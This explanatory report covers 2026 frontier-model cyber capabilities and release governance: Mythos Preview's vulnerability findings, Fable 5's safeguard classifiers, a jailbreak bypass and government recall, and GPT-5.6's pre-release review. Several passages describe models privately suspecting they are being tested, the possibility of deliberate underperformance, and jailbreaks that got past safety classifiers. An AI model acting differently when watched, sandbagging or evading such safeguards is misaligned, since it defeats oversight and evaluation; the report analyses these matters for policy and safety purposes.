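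Staff opinion supported the same conclusion, though not firmly. Of 18 people Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power.

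Anthropic reached this verdict mainly because it had used the model every day and the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In one session, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after twice asking it to check its facts. Such examples are useful, but outsiders cannot tell how representative they are. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

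Tests of hacking ability partly avoid the problems of memorized answers and maximum scores, because software contains an almost unlimited supply of undiscovered flaws. A model that finds a new flaw cannot be repeating an answer from its training data, and there are always more flaws to find. The drawback is that findings must stay secret until the flaws are fixed. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore published a cryptographic fingerprint of some of the unreleased reports. When Anthropic later publishes one of these reports, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the company had it in April. This is a good check on dates and contents, but it does not show how much human help went into a finding.

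### Models that suspect a test

Even an unsaturated test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, and in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests it found evidence that the model was considering, without writing it down, that it might be in a test. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, gave a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour.

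Later models have made that position harder to defend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that awareness has tripled. But if a model considers this possibility in nearly every test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

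Test awareness is less of a problem for the decision to withhold Mythos Preview than for a conclusion that a model is safe enough for staff or the public to use. Anthropic's decision depended on high scores in hacking tests, which are reliable even if the model knows it is being tested, because it cannot fake a working exploit. A model that appears safe in tests, however, may be hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly.

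### How large was the jump?

Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The sceptic wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped, but did not doubt all the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

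Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities that people had often confused. For building exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). It called Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, although the two intervals overlap. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that several of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

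The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect people searching more. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This suggests that earlier models could have found more flaws if people had used them to look. The finding isn't conclusive, because recognising a flaw may be much easier once someone has located it.

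The widely used data-transfer software curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five reports, one of which described a real, low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

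Schneier's objection therefore has some support on finding vulnerabilities. It does not apply to the ability that worried Anthropic most, and there the Firefox comparison, the AI Security Institute's simulations and Epoch AI's index all point to a real advance. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom some had accused of alarmism over the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that hacking abilities had become dangerous enough to make Project Glasswing necessary. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but a commercial motive does not make the measurements wrong, especially those a government body made independently.

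### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. These organisations employ the people who wrote the code, so they could act on the findings quickly.

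Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 (6%), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (12%), according to Anthropic (2026).

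The security company VulnCheck reported a much lower fix rate. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. Much of the gap comes from the denominator, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone. The number of fixes is harder to explain. The 217 come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about as many reported flaws as its dashboard but only a third as many patches. Garrity had pointed out a similar mismatch in September. Neither number includes every fix the partners made in their own products, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total.

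The slowest step is human work. Anthropic or an outside firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October the company said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked to receive everything. This moved the slow work of checking reports to the maintainers. The curl project received 45 reports, and of the first 34 it assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

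The model also overrated the danger of the flaws it found. Independent reviewers checked some of the open-source flaws it had rated serious and confirmed that rating for only 62% of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

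VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The low number is weak evidence of exaggeration, because attackers should exploit few flaws when a programme finds them first. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the debate, since it sells information about which vulnerabilities matter, though anyone can check its arithmetic against Anthropic's ledger.

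Access stayed narrow for months. The programme began with the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic offered everyone else a scanning product based on Opus 4.7, its weaker public model, and the product's users patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It also let verified security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards against hacking. Independent researchers outside the programme could not repeat the Mythos Preview tests. The programme also did not include the small companies with weak defences that the AI Security Institute's results suggest were most at risk. These companies benefited only if a partner or a volunteer fixed the software they used and they installed the update.

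## Claude Fable 5 in 2026, released, recalled and restored

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The company believed its new safeguards would keep customers from using the model's hacking ability. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon got past one of those safeguards, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then shut off access for everyone, and the model returned on 1 July.

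### One model in two releases

Anthropic released the same model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations in Project Glasswing without the safeguards against hacking, because they needed the model's hacking ability to defend their software. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

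With this design, a release criterion has to measure what the public can get from the model with its safeguards in place, because a capability evaluation cannot distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, but the decision to release Fable 5 depended on what it could do for the public under those safeguards. An attacker gains little more from Fable 5 than from a weaker model if the safeguards hold, but gets the full capabilities of Mythos 5 if they fail completely.

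The tests of the safeguards therefore matter as much as the capability evaluations did before. Anthropic judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but, as in its May update on Project Glasswing, gave no pass mark. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also began keeping all customers' traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

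### How the classifiers decide

The classifiers on Fable 5 work in four steps:

1. A user sends a request, and the classifiers check both the request and the answer that the model starts to produce.
2. They look for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model.
3. If they find nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers.
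4. Otherwise they stop Fable 5 from responding, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user receives a notice of the switch.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can get. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because an honest user who is sent to the fallback by mistake still gets an answer from a good model.

Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which models in Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

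The classifiers have to make finer distinctions in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders need the same help. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate |
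| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow |

No classifier can sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, even though this blocks some that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

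To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a cutoff. Suppose also that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful.

| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80, no safety margin | 20 | 100 |
| 50, moderate margin | 5 | 1,000 |
| 20, wide margin | 1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 50 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 20 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each. At that cutoff, about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. The second reduction could still be worthwhile if one of the four requests would have helped someone attack a hospital, but not if all four came from bored teenagers who would have done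 no harm.

At launch, the classifiers on Fable 5 intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Interventions were probably frequent for biologists and professional security testers, and rare for people doing tasks such as drafting letters.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, a user gets past the classifiers with a request they were blocking only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak enables a whole class of them.

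### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking evaluations when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. One outside partner made harmful requests about planning attacks, building exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours.

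The UK AI Security Institute got further in a short test. Within hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes these details from Anthropic's own report on the model.

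The number of hours without a universal jailbreak is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength, since one skilled team can achieve more in a few days than many others can in 1,000 hours. The institute was especially well equipped, having developed an automated way in February to refine jailbreaks without seeing a model's inner workings. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

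Anthropic thought that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. A developer taking this approach releases a model expecting some safeguards to fail, so it needs to decide beforehand which failures it can tolerate.

### The recall

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon took its findings to senior officials. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

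Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. White House adviser David Sacks later said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

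At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

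The recall removed much more than the bypass could have exposed. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, even though they already had the model without Fable 5's safeguards and so had no use for the bypass. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. French politicians took the episode as a warning against depending on technology that another country can switch off.

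On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised that other developers may have to consider whether they could check their users' nationality. A company that can do this could comply with a similar order without cutting off its domestic customers.

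### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and to none of the abilities that made Mythos-class models dangerous.

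Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She had worked on security at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles, according to Fortune (2026). Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "heavy-handed and hasty". She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because any attempt would make the model worse at defence. She later added that the order had not slowed attackers, who kept using GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

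Her judgment deserves weight because she had read the report and few outsiders had. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and ran the comparison with weaker models itself. The public could not check her judgment or the comparison against Amazon's report.

The government published even less evidence. Sacks said only that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had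 not raised this suspicion with the company.

Some critics suspected the order was politically motivated, because Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the court dispute.

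Much of the disagreement seems to come from the two sides judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, all of which a weaker model could also produce. Officials seem to have looked at the model behind the safeguard. On their view, the comparison with Haiku 4.5 is irrelevant, because nobody would gain much by bypassing Haiku 4.5's safeguards, while a safeguard on Fable 5 that has failed once may fail again and allow something worse.

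Amazon's report is weak evidence for this worry, though the worry is reasonable. The safety margin exists so that a partial failure releases only low-risk material, and by Anthropic's account it worked as intended. The UK institute's jailbreak was better evidence that determined attackers might reach the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had reported that jailbreak before the recall. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for shutting the model down completely was weak.

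An independent comparison in July also favoured Fable 5, though it came after the repair. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such results can go out of date quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

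### What the repair cost

To restore Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Anthropic's list of categories puts debugging and secure coding under benign use, which the classifiers are not supposed to block. The fix therefore made Fable 5 less useful for work that makes software safer, in order to stop a technique that, according to Anthropic's own tests, gave attackers only what they could also get from weaker models.

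Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would hurt defenders, but wrong if she meant that nobody could block it. Opus 4.8 reduces the harm to defenders, because it answers the blocked requests and could find the same flaws. The extra protection is also small, because an attacker the new classifier stops can use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7 instead. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce false alarms.

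### No rule for a recall

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch of Fable 5, and the government had not objected, although President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security only a week before, on 2 June. Anthropic had set no rule for when a failed safeguard should lead it to withdraw the model, and the government had published no rule for a recall. With no agreed test, officials and executives argued over one report for a day.

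Anthropic could have promised to follow a simple rule. It would take Fable 5 offline within a day if an independent tester confirmed both that a bypass gave attackers help that no widely available model would give and that the company could not block the bypass within 72 hours. Amazon's bypass would not have met the first condition, so Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic worked on a fix.

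The government might have preferred a stricter rule, under which a developer must withdraw a Mythos-class model after any bypass and repair it before restoring access. Such a rule would have justified the recall. But if Anthropic had known this beforehand, it might well have delayed the launch, because it already expected people to find jailbreaks. It could also have prepared a way to close the public model while letting defenders keep using Mythos 5.

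After the recall, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Such a requirement covers a model's launch but does not settle what should happen if someone breaks a safeguard afterwards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. A company that expects a minor jailbreak to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to report it.

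CNAS proposed a standing process to replace ad hoc decisions. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and assess how serious they are. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from a simple fix to identity checks to cutting off public access. Testing other models would have shown early whether Anthropic's comparison was right.

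### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but the AI industry had no common scale for jailbreaks. After the recall, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published an early version in July.

The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. Breadth is how many targets and kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models he needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily he can obtain the technique. The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

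The table applies the draft to two invented jailbreaks.

| Criterion | Minor jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: free scanning tools find the same flaws | Highest: greatly speeds up expert attackers, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Low: works for a few common types of flaw | Highest: works for almost every kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | High: works on the first try | Highest: works on the first try, and the model does the rest |
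| Discoverability | High: many users would stumble on it | Highest: anyone can copy it from a public website |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor jailbreak is easy to find and use, but it still gets the lowest level because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass was probably close to this case. The universal jailbreak would score lower if a trusted researcher had found it after months of work and kept it secret, because its discoverability would be zero. The assessors may raise the final level, for example when no fix is in sight, but may not lower it, which is a sensible precaution when the company scoring a jailbreak also sells the model.

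Anthropic had an interest in making capability gain the deciding criterion, since its main defence in June was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. However, CNAS independently proposed a scale that also rates a jailbreak as less severe when the abilities it unlocks are already available. The CNAS scale includes a useful criterion that Anthropic's does not list separately, which is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long agentic tasks. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became much more worrying once it worked on such tasks.

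The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The lower score makes sense in this example, since defenders can now find the flaw. But a score would also fall if a rival released an open model that could do the same damage, so the scale permits the risk creep described earlier.

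The draft also does not specify the level at which Anthropic would withdraw a model. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, and to monitor reports around the clock. CNAS listed possible responses but did not tie them to particular scores.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had taken up the idea and proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match Anthropic's criteria. The system was still only a proposal five months after the recall.

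## GPT-5.6 and the US government's classified pre-release review

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government forced Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5, President Trump ordered a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable AI models. He gave officials 60 days to design it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before they finished. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model to about 20 approved companies on 26 June and waited until 9 July to release it to the public. Officials did not publish what test result would have stopped the public release.

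### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review has four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide at what threshold a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
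3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before trusted access. If the order had applied in April, officials could have examined Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's Glasswing partners received it. The order sets no minimum period between trusted access and general release.

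Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This clause does not limit the powers officials have under other laws, and ten days later the administration used one of those powers, export controls, against Fable 5. A developer would also struggle to rely on the clause in court, because the order ends with a standard statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence by order alone and would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

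The government was already testing models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The institute took this as evidence that the government does not need to compel developers to participate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The order adds a formal threshold and lets an intelligence agency decide who has crossed it, but participation remains voluntary. The research service warned that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to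 find the risks.

### Why OpenAI put GPT-5.6 below Critical

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, and Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, but below Critical. A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

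OpenAI's main test for Critical, called VulnLMP, gave Sol the source code of widely used and well-protected software, including browsers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) names Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and Firefox among the targets. Sol could pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. A separate system checked its findings, so a crash counted only as a lead until Sol could show that it was useful to an attacker. Sol found real flaws and built parts of exploits, but it never produced a complete working exploit. In one case, it gained some control over a program through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program.

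The company also reported results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 19 of 197 challenges (10%) | 11 of 205 (5%) |
| UK institute: expert hacking exercises | 95% (± 9.8 points) | 85% (± 11.6 points) |
| UK institute: 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
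| UK institute: second simulated network, with some extra protection | None completed; step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts | Step 21 of 23 in 1 of 10 attempts |

Sol's failure on VulnLMP, a rule-out test for the Critical level, is fairly good evidence that it was below that level, because the definition requires exploits for many systems and Sol did not complete one. According to OpenAI, Sol mainly lacked judgment about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. A skilled human could supply that judgment. The Critical level concerns what a model does without human help, so a test for it can miss much of what an expert could do with Sol.

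Outside tests gave mixed evidence about the risk of releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, had also discovered the most severe flaws that Sol found. This suggests that releasing Sol added little risk. But Sol completed the UK institute's 32-step attack more often than Mythos Preview, which had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, when Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks were much simpler than real ones.

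OpenAI relied on safeguards to limit misuse of Sol. A classifier checks Sol's answers as the model writes them, and in riskier cases a larger model reviews the conversation before the user sees any more. OpenAI said these safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on its earlier models. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but the search missed at least one that worked on Sol, which AI Frontiers later described.

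The executive order's benchmark covers only hacking, but OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 High for biological and chemical risk. Sol scored 48% on a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. SecureBio concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A model with the same biological ability but poor hacking skills would fall outside the order's benchmark.

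### Thirteen days of limited access

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) explains that, in practice, OpenAI sent officials a list of names and they gave feedback.

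OpenAI complied and objected publicly on the same day. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks, and because it wanted to help design a process that would work the same way for every model.

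CAISI, the government's testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

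Without published results or a stated pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days produced a useful review or only a delay. CAISI may have found weaknesses that OpenAI then repaired, or it may have found nothing new. OpenAI gave the three models the same ratings in its June and July system cards, so its own view of how dangerous they were had not changed. The harm done by the wait is also uncertain, though defenders outside the approved group had to go about two weeks without a model that OpenAI considered better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking.

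### Is it a licence?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that the review was voluntary in name only. He thought that after the recall of Fable 5, every developer would read a White House request as a threat, and that OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 with this in mind. People with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Fortune that since Mythos the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

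The White House is right that no statute or order required OpenAI to ask permission, but Conner describes the incentives better. Anthropic had refused officials' request to withdraw Fable 5 and received an export order the same day. Still, OpenAI's agreement is only modest evidence of coercion, because the company also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as influence over the rules it would have to follow. The question would be easier to settle if a developer refused a request to limit a launch and the government did nothing.

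Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. His example of possible abuse is an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. This would fit badly with the order's stated purpose of protecting critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so a rejected applicant would have little basis for an appeal.

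### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Many people had expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." a White House official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

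On 4 August the White House went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. The people at the meeting could not scan or photograph it, so even participating companies have had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. The public knows the contents only from anonymous accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, gathered the main points:

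- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review it.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Some restriction applies to employees' access during the review. This may mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would also limit internal use.

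The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". A voluntary American review could hardly bind that model's developer, Moonshot AI, but the exclusion also covers American open models, whose developers might have taken part. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

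The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also pointed out that a company could avoid the review by keeping its strongest model for internal use. The institute proposed requiring developers to disclose any system above the classified threshold, whatever its stage of development.

The table compares what is publicly known with the six parts of a usable release criterion.

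| Part | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Hacking, especially of critical infrastructure; no account of the attackers or of the steps a model would help with |
| Test | Classified |
| Threshold | Classified, and shared with developers "as appropriate" |
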